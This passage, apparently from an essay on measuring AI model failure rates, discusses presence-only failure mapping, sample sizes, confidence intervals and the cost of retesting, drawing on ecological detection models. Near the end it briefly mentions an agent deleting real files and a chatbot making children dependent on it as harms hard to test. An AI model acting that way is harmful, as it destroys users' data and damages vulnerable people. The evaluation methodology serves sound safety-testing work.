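| English, long | 4% | 74 | 82 |
| Other language, short | 2% | 149 | 498 |
| Other language, long | 8% | 36 | 124 |

Ecologists make the same allowance when planning a search for a rare species. The models in *Detecting target species* combine assumptions about how many sites the species occupies with the chance of detecting it at each one.

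With 200 tests per round for neglected regions, the developer could run 36 tests in each of five regions. A region with no failures in 36 tests could still have a failure rate of 5%, so the developer should not mark it as safe. If 20 regions each have a failure rate of 8%, on average one of them will show no failures in 36 tests.

If exactly one of the 36 tests fails, that is reason enough to send more tests to the region in the next round. But the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 14.5%, so we still know little about whether the region is riskier than the others.

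Showing that a repair has worked takes more tests. Suppose a developer claims to have cut a failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By Kaur's calculation, 458 tests without a failure would be ten times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. But an assistant that had improved to 0.5% would have only about a 10% chance of passing all 458.

### Running the model again

The strongest objection to presence-only mapping is that testers can often rerun an AI model cheaply. They can then record both successes and failures and fit an ordinary classifier, which needs no background points or guesses about testing effort.

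Testers can measure many failures directly by running new tests. Suppose an assistant is still available, a program can check its answers, and each prompt costs one cent to run and check. For $100, a tester could run 10,000 prompts spread evenly over the four regions and expect 375 failures. If long prompts truly fail 4 times as often as short ones, the tester could estimate that ratio to be between about 3.1 and 5.2. The tester would also learn the actual failure rates. No correction to the original 215 records could provide this much information, so the old records would mainly be useful for suggesting features and prompts to try.

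The new successes have to be compared with the new failures. Combining them with the 215 old failures brings back the original bias. If the new successes come equally from all four regions, this combination gives relative failure rates of about 1 : 2.1 : 0.25 : 0.36, while the true rates are 1 : 4 : 2 : 8.

Retesting is less practical when someone has to check each output by hand. If a lawyer needs five minutes to look for invented citations in an answer, checking 10,000 answers would take more than 800 hours. The developer could still have the lawyer check a few hundred answers at random, and could use a map to help decide where the lawyer should spend the remaining time.

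Rare failures are a harder problem. If an assistant fails on one prompt in 100,000, a random test of 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of producing at least one failure. Kaur considers a developer who can run at most 100,000 prompts and wants to know whether a failure rate is at some suspected level or at half of it. If the suspected level is below about 1.4 in 100,000, Kaur calculates that even finding no failures would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

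Users may already have reported 50 such failures, which would have taken at least five million uses to produce. No affordable random test could replace the information in those reports. The developer can compare the reported prompts with a sample of ordinary ones to find features that are more common among the failures, then test new prompts with those features. If one in 50 of the new prompts fails, the developer has found a region where the failure rate is 2,000 times the average, and can study it with an ordinary log of successes and failures.

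Nobody can retest a withdrawn model, and outsiders may not be able to reproduce a company's hidden instructions, tools and private data. Some failures depend on what happens to people over time, so sending a chatbot 10,000 prompts in an afternoon won't show whether it makes children dependent on it. It would also be wrong to let an agent delete real files just to count how often it does so.

In these cases, a presence-only map may still help a company that kept its conversation logs and user complaints, but press reports of harm usually leave out the inputs needed for the map.
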